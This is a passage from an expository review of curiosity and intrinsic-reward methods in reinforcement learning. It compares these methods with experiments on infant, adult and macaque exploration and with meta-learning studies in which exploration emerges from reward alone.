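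For a large neural network, nobody can keep track of a probability for every possible hypothesis, so designers use approximations. Bellemare and colleagues proposed prediction gain, $\log\rho'-\log\rho$, which is how much better the density model predicts a screen after training on it once. For a broad class of models they proved that

$$\mathrm{IG}\le\log\rho'-\log\rho\le\frac{1}{\hat N},$$

with natural logarithms throughout, including in the formula for information gain. Information gain and counting are therefore closely related, since an agent learns little from a screen it has effectively seen many times.

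The proof also shows that a bonus shrinking as fast as $1/\hat N$ can fade before the agent has learned enough. Earlier work had shown that no such bonus guarantees nearly optimal exploration. The larger bonus $\hat N^{-1/2}$ avoids this particular problem. Another remedy is to look ahead, though this takes far more computation. An agent that maximises all the information it will ever gain can behave optimally, whereas one that maximises only the information it gains at each step does not.

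Information gain also differs from the value of information. A bit about sunrise on Mars adds as much information gain as a bit about sunrise on Earth, even if the agent could use only one of them.

### Paying for improvement

In 1991 Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for getting better at prediction, not for being wrong. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), he describes four networks that together learn to seek situations where the agent expects its predictions to become more reliable. If $e_n$ is the agent's error at something and $e_{n+1}$ its error after one more experience, the reward is

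$$i=e_n-e_{n+1}.$$

Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan later built a robot whose curiosity mechanism steered it towards situations where it learned fastest, as Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) describe in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*.

Learning progress looks like the best of these rewards in the example with the three screens, but it is the hardest to measure because real errors fluctuate. Suppose that the error on the noise alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 instead of staying at 0.5. On half of the visits, the agent's error falls by 0.2, which is more than its true progress of 0.125 between the third and fourth visits to the pattern. If the designer rewards improvements and ignores setbacks, the agent earns an average of 0.1 per visit from the noise indefinitely, so it goes back to watching the noise.

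The agent could smooth out fluctuations by averaging its errors over many visits, but it would then notice progress late, perhaps after it had already learned the pattern. It also has to decide which visits to group together. Easy situations can hide its progress on hard ones if the groups are too broad, while very narrow groups contain hardly any data. To measure progress exactly, it would have to keep an old copy of its model and test both versions on the same material, which multiplies the computation. In 2017 Pathak and colleagues knew of no feasible way to measure learning progress for agents that see images, and a year later Burda and colleagues still considered such methods hard to scale up.

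Compression progress extends the idea to everything the agent has ever observed. In Schmidhuber's scheme, the agent stores its whole history $h$ and keeps trying to describe it more briefly. If $L(h)$ is the length of its current description in bits and $L'(h)$ the length after it improves its method, the reward is the number of bits saved:

$$i=L(h)-L'(h).$$

If a light flashes red and green in turn 1,000 times, an agent that hasn't noticed the pattern needs 1,000 bits to record the colours. Once it notices, it might need only 50, and its reward is the 950 bits saved. After that, the light is boring. If a fair coin toss determined each colour, the agent would almost always need about 1,000 bits however hard it tried, so it would earn no reward. Schmidhuber's own extreme cases are an agent that sits in the dark and one that watches white noise, both of which soon stop earning rewards.

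Unlike simple learning progress, this reward can come from thinking about old observations. Newton's law of gravity gave a shorter description of many falls people had already seen, and Schmidhuber considers such a large reduction in description length a discovery. The scheme also avoids the danger Alexander raises, that an AI pursuing complexity would replace people with random noise, because the AI can make no progress on noise. It does not address his other worry, that an AI would lose interest in people once it had learned all it could about them.

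No general method can find the shortest description of an arbitrary history, so the reward depends on how good the agent's compressor is. An agent with a poor compressor might give up on a regularity that another agent would find rewarding. Repeatedly recompressing a lifetime's observations would also take a great deal of computation. Schmidhuber nevertheless argues that designers should build in such a drive, because an agent that had to discover for itself that curiosity is useful could waste an enormous amount of time. He assumes that better explanations always help an agent achieve its goals, and explicitly sets aside the possibility that curiosity could be harmful.

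### Control instead of knowledge

Empowerment measures how much an agent could influence what it will later observe. Salge and colleagues define it as the greatest possible mutual information between the agent's actions $A$ and its later observations $S'$:

$$\mathcal E(s)=\max_{p(a)}I(A;S'\mid s).$$

In a predictable world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. An agent in the middle of an open grid can move in four directions, so its empowerment over one step is $\log_2 4=2$ bits. In a dead end, where three of its four moves leave it in place, it has two possible outcomes, or 1 bit. In a locked box where no action changes anything, its empowerment is zero. Designers can also measure empowerment over longer sequences of actions. By that measure, a person with a door key has more empowerment than a person without one, because the key opens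 up places that take several steps to reach.

An agent that seeks empowerment would prefer one of the three screens only if watching it changed what the agent could do. A television that it can switch on and off gives it a little control, but random channels add no more because it cannot choose among them. The agent would also keep seeking control after it knew everything about its world. Empowerment is therefore an intrinsic reward but not curiosity in the strict sense, though an agent may have to explore to find out where it has the most control.

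Salge and colleagues let agents with different bodies rearrange a three-dimensional world of blocks, with empowerment as their only motive. The agents changed the world in ways that suited their bodies, and in one experiment they dealt with hazards to survive and make more of the world accessible. But an agent in a place with many options may have no reason to leave. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* notes that it could stay in a fairly small area and switch among the states within reach.

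### When a bonus distracts from the task

A curiosity bonus helps an agent find a rare reward, but can later draw the agent away from it. Suppose an agent discounts each later step by 1%, a goal worth 1 point lies 20 steps away, and reaching the goal ends the game. The goal is worth about 0.82 now. A noisy screen that gives a bonus of $0.5w$ at every step, where $w$ is the bonus's weight, is worth $50w$ if the agent watches forever. At $w=0.1$ the screen is worth 5 and the agent never leaves it, but at $w=0.01$ it is worth only 0.5 and the agent goes to the goal.

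Lowering the bonus's weight therefore works once the agent knows about the goal. Before that, the agent has received no reward from the task, so even a tiny bonus for watching noise is the best reward it has found. A smaller weight alone cannot solve the noisy-TV problem in the tasks that most need a bonus.

A curiosity bonus can also shape what an agent does after it has learned to score. Once agents trained with Random Network Distillation had collected the rewards they had learned to get, they often began interacting with dangerous objects, jumping back and forth over a moving skull or walking between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and rare in the agent's experience. This behavior does little harm in a game, but a robot that behaved the same way could wreck itself.

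Designers can reduce the conflict by letting the bonus fade, as in the formula that Alet and colleagues' search found. Burda and colleagues instead estimated future task reward and future bonus separately. They treated the end of a game as the end of all task reward, so that an agent could not gain by collecting an easy reward, dying and starting again. They let the bonus carry over into the next game, because otherwise an agent that died would lose all the discoveries it might still make, and it would be too cautious to try a difficult jump towards a secret room. A bonus generally adds little when a task already rewards nearly every useful step.

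### Where the methods stand in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still fixing problems in the curiosity methods published in 2018. *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) identifies two serious drawbacks of Random Network Distillation. The designer has to set up the random network properly, and the bonus disappears over time because the second network learns to imitate the random one everywhere, even in places the agent has hardly visited. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) trains the second network to predict random samples from a normal distribution instead of one fixed answer, and uses statistics of its errors to make the bonus more consistent. Its analysis assumes that the distributions for different states are independent, although similar states tend to have similar distributions.

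A robot experiment shows more clearly how much curiosity contributes. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) simulated a robot like a small truck crane, with a camera, touch sensors and a movable arm. Its commands, such as "push red cube", combined six verbs, six colours and five shapes into 180 possible sentences. The robot trained on 60 of them and was tested on the other 120. Whenever it achieved any possible goal, even the wrong one, a tutor's voice named what it had done.

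The robots earned rewards for carrying out commands, moving unpredictably and gaining information. The researchers measured information gain as the divergence between the robot's internal estimates before and after each observation. They compared three groups of ten robots. One group received no reward for information, another received it for sight, touch and arm position, and the third also received it for the tutor's voice.

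After 60,000 rounds of training, the robots with full curiosity succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they had never trained on, and the robots without curiosity succeeded on 41%. After another 60,000 rounds, the second group reached 80.8%. Curiosity therefore roughly halved the training needed, but the robots could learn nearly as well without it if they trained for longer. Success also depended heavily on vocabulary size. With only four verbs, four colours and three shapes, even the robots with full curiosity succeeded on only 29% of new commands. Partway through training, the curious robots often did things that looked like play and achieved no commanded goal.

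The result applies to one kind of simulated robot in a simple world, and the researchers were not trying to show that their method beats other AI systems. But it is good evidence about the drive reading for machines, because the researchers varied the drive while keeping the task the same. The robots without the drive still learned, but more slowly.

No single formula for intrinsic reward has proved best. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, from September 2026, still finds characteristic failures in the existing ones, and proposes combining several so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. It also proposes giving agents limited energy, so that they cannot sustain behaviour they would otherwise repeat forever. An agent that had to find food, for example, could not watch a noisy television indefinitely, even if its reward formula gave it no reason to stop.

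## Checking which artificial reward matches human and animal curiosity

A formula that makes a robot explore can also be a hypothesis about why a baby explores. Researchers have tested four rewards from machine learning as hypotheses of this kind: novelty, prediction error (or surprise), information gain and learning progress. They let people or animals choose among easy material, material that takes time to learn and random material, and ask which reward would lead an artificial agent to make the same choices.

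Interest in easy material should fade under all four rewards. Random material can hold an agent's attention indefinitely if the reward is novelty or prediction error, but interest in it should fade if the reward is information gain or learning progress. Any of these rewards can draw a subject to the random material early in a test, so the most telling evidence is whether the subject stays there.

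Novelty and surprise are easy to confuse. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues, in *Curiosity-driven exploration*, give the example of a sequence that repeats AAAB. B is rarer than A, and therefore more novel, but it is no more surprising to someone who has learned the pattern and expects both equally.

### Infants who look away

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed 42 infants aged seven and eight months an animated box that repeatedly opened to reveal either a toy or nothing. The toy's chance of appearing varied from 0 to 100% between sequences, and each sequence ran until the infant looked away for one second. The researchers calculated how surprising each event would be to an ideal observer who had seen the same sequence. After four toys in a row, the observer's estimate of the chance of another toy is 5 in 6. A fifth toy would have a surprise of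 $-\log_2(5/6)$, or about 0.26 bits, and an empty box would have a surprise of 2.58 bits.

Infants were more likely to look away when an event was very predictable or very surprising. They were least likely to look away when an event carried about 1.25 bits of surprise, which corresponds to a 42% chance of happening. The effect was small in the first experiment but much larger in a second, in which 30 infants watched toys pop out of three boxes.

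Infants tended to look away from very surprising events, which suggests they were not simply seeking surprise. The result also fits poorly with information gain, because an event that surprising can change beliefs a lot. After four toys in a row, for example, an empty box is about that surprising, and it changes the ideal observer's beliefs about twenty times as much as a fifth toy does. Kidd and colleagues suggest that such events may be too much work to remember, or may signal that the sequence is unlearnable. The second explanation fits learning progress.

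Francesco Poli and colleagues tested information gain more directly. Eight-month-olds saw a shape appear in the middle of a screen and then in one of four places. In each sequence, the shape had a 100%, 80% or 60% chance of reappearing in the most likely place. In *Individual Differences in Infants’ Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (2025), de Boer, Poli and colleagues analysed data from this experiment and a later one with the same task. Infants looked longer at reappearances that should have changed their expectations more, while surprise made no reliable difference. They also turned to the shape 180 milliseconds faster when it appeared in the most likely place, so they had evidently learned the pattern.

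This is compatible with the earlier result, because de Boer and colleagues tested whether looking time rose or fell steadily with surprise, and a curve that peaks in the middle may have no overall slope. The results conflict more seriously over information gain, which predicted looking in one task but would have predicted the wrong response to very surprising events in the other.

The researchers also tested the children's intelligence at age three and a half. Their planned linear analysis showed no relation between IQ and how closely an infant's looking had followed information gain. A more flexible analysis did show a relation, but mainly among the 20 infants whose looking had followed information gain most closely. With so few children, this is weak evidence that curiosity in infancy improves later thinking.

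### Adults and an unlearnable game

Older children and adults can choose what to learn about. Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) had 102 four-year-olds guess where cartoon characters were hiding (*Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*). The children could switch characters at any time, and they favoured characters that were newer to them or on which they were making more progress. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues found that people stayed longer with a sequence when they were learning faster, and that novelty and expected progress both influenced which sequence they chose next.

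*Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) analysed the choices of 382 adults who repeatedly guessed which of two foods a monster liked. The monsters belonged to four families. In three families, the monsters' appearance determined the answer. In the fourth, the answer was random, so nobody could learn to predict it. After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more with whichever families they chose. The researchers asked one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test. The other group could do as they pleased.

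| What determined the food | Share of guesses, group told to learn (196) | Share of guesses, free group (186) |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| One feature, with another that was irrelevant | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features in combination | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Nothing: the answer was random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

The people who were trying to learn spent the most time on the random game, which was impossible to learn. They didn't know it was random and expected a test on every game, so they may have persisted out of duty rather than from the attraction to noise seen in the noisy-TV problem. The free group, which wasn't asked to learn, is better evidence about curiosity. It slightly favoured the easiest game, but about 30% of its members mastered all three learnable games.

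Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the person's recent success rate at each game and the change in that rate, which served as the measure of learning progress. A model with both fitted better than one with either alone for 71% of the group told to learn and 74% of the free group. Some people mainly chose games with low success rates, much as an agent rewarded for prediction error would. Others mainly followed learning progress and were less drawn to the random game. About 64% of those who followed progress mastered all three learnable games, compared with 35% of those who mainly chose games with low success rates.

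People also find progress hard to measure. Ten and colleagues calculated it by comparing the earlier and later parts of the last 15 guesses. Over so few guesses, luck can look like progress, even in the random game.

Researchers also disagree about how to calculate learning progress. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi (2024), in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue that the reward should depend on the size of a change in performance, whether performance improves or declines. A sudden decline can mean that a rule has changed and there is something new to learn. But using absolute values also rewards every chance fluctuation, so an agent that didn't average over many attempts would be even more attracted to noise.

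### Macaques who call up a puppet

An animal may look at something surprising without going on to investigate it. So Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques*, gave 11 adult Japanese macaques a touchscreen game in which they had to press one of two buttons to make a puppet pop up from behind a hedge. The monkeys got no food for playing. In one experiment, one button made the puppet appear in nearly the same place every time, while the other made its position vary moderately around a place that shifted every five presses. In another experiment, the monkeys chose between moderate variation and a puppet that could appear anywhere.

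The monkeys had favourite colours or sides, so the researchers also ran sessions with the same buttons and sounds but no puppet. In the first experiment, the eight monkeys that played enough to be included chose the moderate button 57.1% of the time with the puppet and 47.5% without it. In the second experiment, with only five monkeys, the figures were 59.9% and 46.4%. When the monkeys chose the same button twice in a row, they took about half as long to press the moderate one again as the predictable one, and about a third as long as the random one.

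A reward for surprise or for seeing the puppet in new places would have favoured the random puppet. A reward for learning progress fits better, because the moderate puppet's usual place kept changing and could be learned again. But Iki and colleagues did not test whether the monkeys learned to predict the puppet, and the monkeys' preferences didn't change reliably as they played. The monkeys may just have liked a moderate amount of movement. Their preference was also modest, and in the sessions with the puppet alone it was too small to distinguish from an even split.

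### A noisy television for people

The best test of whether people lose interest in randomness suggests that they don't. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), people clicked through a network of 61 images, each with three discs below it that led to other images. A route of six images led to a goal, and wrong turns led to traps. One disc on the route led to a region of 50 images, where two of the three discs brought up another of the 50 at random and the third led back to the route.

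Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but the researchers had made two of them practically impossible to reach. Each person therefore kept finding the same goal, and its value varied from person to person. Those who found the 2-franc goal had a good reason to keep looking, while those who found the 4-franc goal had none.

The 2-franc group searched longest and spent the most time in the random region, and its searches got no shorter over the four remaining rounds. An agent rewarded for information gain would have explored the region less as it learned how the region worked. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept exploring there, although they had already found the best goal. Being lost doesn't fully explain this behavior, since 30 of the 57 participants in the analysis later drew the whole route correctly. The researchers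 excluded four people who took more than three times as many steps as their group's average, so the analysis may understate how much people wandered.

Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four models of these choices. The model that rewarded novelty, meaning rarely seen images, fitted best, followed by the one that rewarded information gain. The model that rewarded surprise and the one with no intrinsic reward did worse. By the fifth round, the novelty model correctly predicted more than 60% of individual clicks, compared with 33% by guessing. However, it has about 30 adjustable parameters, and the researchers think it summarises the behaviour well but may not describe what people were thinking.

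The random region was also more interesting than a flickering grey screen. Each click brought up a distinct picture, which the researchers compare to changing channels or scrolling through videos. People might keep looking at random pictures even if they quickly tire of meaningless noise. So how the learner groups images matters as much as the formula, for a novelty reward as for a pseudo-count.

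### When novelty is the better guide

Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that neither novelty nor moderate difficulty is always the best thing to pursue. Suppose that $p_k$ is the chance of needing to know about item $k$ in future, $h_k$ is how often one has encountered it, and $\gamma_k$ is how easy it is to learn. Confidence about the item is $c_k=1-e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$, which rises quickly at first and then levels off. The total value of one's knowledge is $V=\sum_k p_k c_k$, so the value of one more encounter is

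$$\frac{dV}{dh_k}=\gamma_k\,p_k\,e^{-\gamma_k h_k}.$$

Dubey and Griffiths propose that curiosity approximates this quantity. If past encounters don't predict future need, $p_k$ is the same for every item, and curiosity among equally learnable items is highest for those never encountered before. But if the items encountered most often are the ones that will come up again, $p_k$ is proportional to $h_k$, and curiosity is proportional to $\gamma_k h_k e^{-\gamma_k h_k}$. This peaks at $h_k=1/\gamma_k$, when confidence is about 63%. Someone who lives in San Francisco has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, Kenya, until they take a job there.

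To test this, the researchers had people rate their curiosity about 40 trivia questions and then choose which answers to see, each of which took ten seconds. Before people chose, the researchers announced a quiz on ten of the questions, with 8 cents for each correct answer. They told one group that the quiz would favour questions people already felt confident about, and the other that it would pick questions at random. Among the 253 people in the analysis, the first group mostly looked up answers to questions they were moderately confident about, and the second mostly looked up answers to those they were least confident about.

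A second experiment used three games of increasing difficulty and paid a 25-cent bonus for success at one of them. People practised the middle game most when each game was equally likely to be chosen for the bonus. They switched to the hardest game if they had already practised more, or if that game had an 80% chance of being chosen.

These results support the pay-off reading of the prediction, because people adjusted what they sought to what would be useful. They are weaker evidence about curiosity in the strict sense, since the answers could earn people money. The initial ratings are more relevant to that, because people gave them before they heard how the quiz questions would be chosen. Both groups were most curious about questions they were moderately confident about, though the relationship was weak. This would make sense if people usually assume that the future will resemble the past.

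The theory also helps explain the search for novelty among the 61 images. A goal that people had not yet found had to be somewhere they hadn't been, so rarely seen images were a reasonable place to look. But the theory doesn't explain why people who had found the best goal kept exploring. The value of information also depends on the effort needed to get it, whereas *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (2026) reports that expecting more effort does not change how curious people are. People may feel curious about whatever they expect to learn from, and weigh the effort separately when they decide whether to pursue it.

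### What the rewards leave out

None of the four rewards makes an agent afraid of new things. Wild orangutans watched an unfamiliar log full of honey but rarely touched it, whereas an agent rewarded for novelty would have gone straight to it. Modirshanechi, Kondrakiewicz and colleagues describe evidence that dopamine released in one part of the brain is related to avoiding new objects, perhaps because the animal judges them threatening. A realistic model would therefore need a separate estimate of danger, which could outweigh the attraction of novelty.

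Animals also stop exploring after a while. An artificial agent that has learned one thing moves on to the next as long as anything offers a reward. The macaques, however, became slower to press the buttons, and the same three dropped out of both experiments. Iki and colleagues cite a study in which children under 22 months never played a touchscreen game for more than five minutes. None of the formulas includes tiredness or a general loss of interest in information.

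Perhaps the largest omission is that people are often curious about one particular question. A reader who wants to know who committed the murder will not be satisfied by an equally informative fact about the butler's childhood. Ady, Shariff and colleagues (2022), in *Five Properties of Specific Curiosity You Didn't Know Curious Machines Should Have*, list what they consider the most important features of this kind of curiosity:

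1. It is directed at something the learner knows it doesn't know.
2. It stops when the learner finds the answer.
3. Learners deliberately expose themselves to things that will make them curious, as when a reader goes back to a bookshop for another mystery.
4. It is temporary.
5. Its separate episodes add up to coherent learning over the long term.

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with these properties. It pursued specific targets in a small grid and learned to return to places that had made it curious. By contrast, the four standard rewards measure how new or informative an observation is, whatever it is about. An agent that follows learning progress would readily abandon a question for a faster source of progress, even though the way its interest fades as learning slows may look like a question being answered.

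People also learn by asking. Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014), in *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, showed 16-month-olds pairs of unfamiliar objects and waited for them to point at one. An adult then demonstrated how to use either that object or the other. Ten minutes later, the infants were better at copying the demonstration if it had used the object they pointed at, although they had watched both kinds of demonstration equally closely. An agent could learn to ask questions under any of the four rewards, but none of the formulas accounts for who is likely to know the answer.

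Finally, people may sample one thing repeatedly before they look elsewhere. In *A dual information seeking strategy improves imprecise human inferences*, 420 people could sample several options without earning anything. At the start, they often sampled one option several times in a row, but they also tended to sample whatever they were most uncertain about. Artificial neural networks that were trained to do the task well also learned to sample uncertain options, but they did not learn to repeat one option at the start.

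### Childhood as a time to explore

*Edge structure influences infants’ and toddlers’ engagement with natural scenes* (2026) cites several studies in which older infants preferred more complex images than younger ones did. A reward for learning progress can explain this shift without itself changing, because infants master the material that once interested them and become able to learn from material that was too hard before.

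The psychologist Alison Gopnik has proposed that childhood evolved as a protected period for exploration. Because adults feed and defend them, children can try unlikely possibilities and make mistakes, then use what they have learned when they grow up. She compares this to computer searches that begin by trying widely different solutions and gradually shift to refining the best one. The formula that Alet and colleagues' search found shifts from curiosity to the task in a similar way.

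Emily Liquin and Gopnik tested the proposal with a task in which trying something could bring a loss, but avoiding it could leave a false belief uncorrected. Preschool and early school-age children explored more than adults and were better at discovering the true rule, even though they expected exploring to bring losses, just as the adults did. When adults saw the kind of evidence that children had gathered, they learned as children do, so the difference came more from what people tried than from how well they could reason about the results.

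This is good evidence that children explore more than adults in at least one setting where exploring can lose them points. It doesn't show that childhood evolved for exploration, and children may also care less than adults about losing points. Iki and colleagues say that young mammals are generally more curious and playful than adults, and they too suggest that parental care makes this possible. Hawaiian crows are an exception, since their young are warier than the adults.

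The table compares what each reward predicts with the behaviour researchers have observed.

| Observed behaviour | Novelty | Prediction error | Information gain | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infants look away from very surprising events | No | No | No | Yes, if the events seem unlearnable |
| Infants look longer when an event is more informative | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Adults told to learn favour a random game | No | Yes | Only at first | Only at first |
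| Macaques prefer moderate to high variation | No | No | Yes, if they are learning | Yes, if they are learning |
| People keep returning to random pictures | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Curiosity about a question ends with its answer | No | No | Partly | Partly |
| Animals avoid some new things | No | No | No | No |

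## Testing whether exploration appears when only results are rewarded

An agent may not need a bonus for novelty or learning progress if it can learn that exploring leads to better results. Zheng and colleagues used meta-reinforcement learning to train a network with memory. This method trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn within each new one. The network explored without a bonus for novelty or learning progress.

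### Learning within a task and across tasks

Training repeats four steps:

1. The trainer draws a task at random, such as a row of slot-machine arms with unknown payouts, which researchers call a bandit.
2. The agent attempts the task many times with fixed weights. It has a memory, and its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed, so its later choices can depend on earlier results.
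3. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to increase the total reward over all these attempts.
4. The trainer wipes the agent's memory and draws another task.

The outer loop slowly adjusts the weights over thousands of tasks. The inner loop is the agent's fast adaptation within one task, which happens in its memory, so the agent keeps adapting to new tasks after training ends. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the need to explore is implicit in the objective. An attempt that earns little reward can still raise the total reward if the agent learns from it how to do better in the remaining attempts.

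*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) tested this with a bandit task in which the agent had to give up immediate reward to get information. Of the first ten arms, one, the target, paid 5 and the others paid 1. An eleventh arm paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which arm was the target, so 0.2 meant the second arm. Each game lasted five pulls, and each new game had a new target. On the first pull, the eleventh arm paid 0.55 on average and any other arm 1.4. The table gives the average total for three strategies, both in this game and in a variant where the target is redrawn after every pull.

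| Strategy over five pulls | Target stays put | Target redrawn every pull |
|---|---|---|
| Pull the eleventh arm once, then follow what it revealed | 20.55 | 6.15 |
| Try the other arms in turn, and stay with the target if it turns up | 11 | 7 |
| Pull one of the other arms throughout | 7 | 7 |

Although payouts were its only reward, the agent learned the best strategy for its game, which was to pull the eleventh arm once and then the target four times. In the variant, the eleventh arm reveals only where the target has just been, so training for total payout would favour never pulling it.

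In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) gave an agent two attempts to find a target in each unfamiliar maze. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.04 for each step. Successful searches averaged 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second, so the agent usually used what it had found. Occasionally it forgot where the target was and searched again.

Their bandit results are weak evidence that the agent seeks information, because an agent can score well on such a task while exploring very little. With five arms and 100 pulls, the trained agent averaged 78.7 points, compared with 49.9 for random pulling and 78.3 for the Gittins index, a standard method for balancing exploration and exploitation. But a method that always pulled the arm with the best record so far still averaged 74.8.

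### Removing one condition at a time

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, tried to identify what makes exploration appear. They hypothesised that an agent with a purely greedy objective, which rewards only results, will explore under three conditions:

1. The environment has recurring structure, so what the agent learns early stays useful.
2. The agent remembers earlier attempts.
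3. Training assigns credit over a long horizon, so an action can earn credit for rewards it makes possible in later attempts.

They trained Llama 3.2, a language model with about three billion weights, to estimate the value of each action from a record of recent actions, observations and rewards. In one task, it chose among three slot-machine arms. In the other, Frozen Lake, it had to cross a small grid without falling into holes. Reaching the goal in $t$ steps gave a reward of $1/t$. After each attempt (one pull or one crossing), a new version of the task replaced the current one with probability $1/n$, so each version lasted $n$ attempts on average.

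The researchers varied $n$, the length of the record in tokens, and whether training counted rewards from later attempts. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of an agent that already knows the best actions.

| Condition | Three-armed bandit | Frozen Lake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 attempts per task, 1,024 tokens, later rewards count | 0.704 | 0.670 |
| 10 attempts per task | 0.509 | 0.441 |
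| 3 attempts per task | 0.325 | 0.254 |
| 1 attempt per task | 0.043 | −0.050 |
| 256 tokens of memory | 0.792 | 0.120 |
| 128 tokens | 0.574 | 0.047 |
| 64 tokens | 0.547 | −0.001 |
| 32 tokens | −0.052 | Not reported |
| Later rewards do not count | Little change | 0.408 |

The scores do not fully support Rentschler and Roberts's conclusion that exploration vanishes without recurring structure or memory. If the bandit changes after every pull, no agent can average above zero, because nothing it learns applies to the next pull. An agent with a very short memory cannot use what it finds, so its score would collapse even if it kept investigating. The experiments show that the agent learned to benefit from information when it could, but they are less direct evidence that it sought information out.

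The researchers also mapped where the agent spent its time in one Frozen Lake grid, over ten trials. In the first three attempts, it spent 85% of its steps on the starting square or the one below it, and about 9% in holes. From the eighth attempt on, it spent 73% of its steps on those two squares and 0.2% in holes. It had learned to avoid the holes and was moving further from the start, though in some trials it wasted time walking into walls or never found the goal.

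The third condition mattered less than Rentschler and Roberts expected. The agent's bandit score hardly changed when training ignored rewards from later attempts, even though the agent then had no incentive to gather information for them. Their explanation starts from Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible payouts for each arm, draws a random value from each range and pulls the arm with the highest draw. An arm with few pulls has a wide range, so it sometimes gets the highest draw. As evidence accumulates, the ranges narrow and the best arm gets the highest draw nearly every time.

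Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the language model's estimates vary almost at random with the details of the long record it reads, and that this variation has the same effect as the random draws in Thompson sampling. They call this pseudo-Thompson sampling. As evidence, they found that the agent's choices varied a lot at first and became more consistent with experience. They think random variation can't replace a real incentive to explore in Frozen Lake, because the value of a move there depends on a long sequence of later moves and the model's estimates are too poor.

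They acknowledge that they have no theoretical proof of this mechanism. A simpler possibility is that their bandit, like Duan and colleagues', requires little exploration. If they are right about the mechanism, the agent seeks information only in the broadest sense, because it gathers information as a by-product of noisy estimates, much like an agent that acts at random a small percentage of the time.

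### Agents that never learn to explore

Training can fail to produce exploration even when all three conditions hold. In *First-Explore, then Exploit*, Norman and Clune (2023) gave agents 100 pulls on a bandit in which one arm always paid 0.5. The other arms averaged 0, but the best of them paid more than the safe arm. In four of five training runs, Duan and colleagues' method produced an agent that pulled only the safe arm and earned 50 points. The five runs averaged 56, compared with 123 for Thompson sampling, and longer training did not help. In a maze where most of the apparent prizes were traps, the same method produced agents that spun on the spot.

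Norman and Clune trace the failure to the start of training. An untrained agent that finds an excellent arm does not reliably go back to it, so trying unknown arms lowers its total reward. Training therefore makes it try them less, and it never learns to return to the good ones. When the safe arm gave a reward of 0, so that exploring did not lower reward on average, the same method produced agents that explored well.

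Wang and colleagues' agent probably escaped this trap because the information it gained was so valuable. An agent that used the information in only 6% of later pulls would have made up the reward lost in getting it. Rentschler and Roberts may have avoided the trap by training on records of random play, which included exploratory actions whether or not the agent itself would have chosen them.

These failures show that the pay-off reading isn't true of every trained agent. However long the agents trained, they kept passing up information that could have more than doubled their reward. Norman and Clune solved the problem by training one policy to explore and another to exploit, and rewarding the first for discoveries that helped the second. Their agent averaged 128 points, but their method amounts to rewarding useful information directly.

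Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, measured exploration by counting choices, which avoids the difficulty with scores. Their agents chose between two arms. One always gave a reward of 0. The other's average reward varied from task to task around −1, so it was usually worse but occasionally much better. They calculated that trying the uncertain arm is worthwhile only if tasks differ enough, rewards are not too noisy and the agent has enough pulls left. They then trained agents under many combinations of these conditions and counted how often each agent pulled the uncertain arm in tests where that arm was always worse. The agents explored under roughly the conditions where exploring was calculated to be worthwhile, and otherwise chose the safe arm from the start.

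Whether a network learned to explore also depended partly on chance. The researchers trained 1,000 networks on a task where exploring was only slightly better than not exploring. Some learned to explore and others never pulled the uncertain arm, although the networks differed only in their random starting points. When one strategy was clearly better, all 1,000 behaved similarly.

### Natural selection as an outer loop

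Natural selection resembles the outer loop because it favours whatever leaves more offspring over whole lives, with no separate credit for finding things out. The resemblance is partly mathematical. One way to train a network is to make small random mutations to its weights and keep or reject them based on its performance. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues proved in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) that, for very small mutations, this is equivalent on average to gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in the direction that reduces error. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) derives natural selection and most common learning algorithms from a single equation.

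The analogy has limits. Whitelam and colleagues' proof assumes a fixed measure of success, but animals evolve alongside one another, and *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that the behaviour of some agents affects the fitness of others. An engineer can also choose tasks in which exploring is useful. Evolution shapes what animals find rewarding, much as the searches over reward functions do for agents, and each animal learns from those rewards. The outer loop in these experiments shapes the agent's behaviour directly, so it can produce exploration without producing a reward for exploring.

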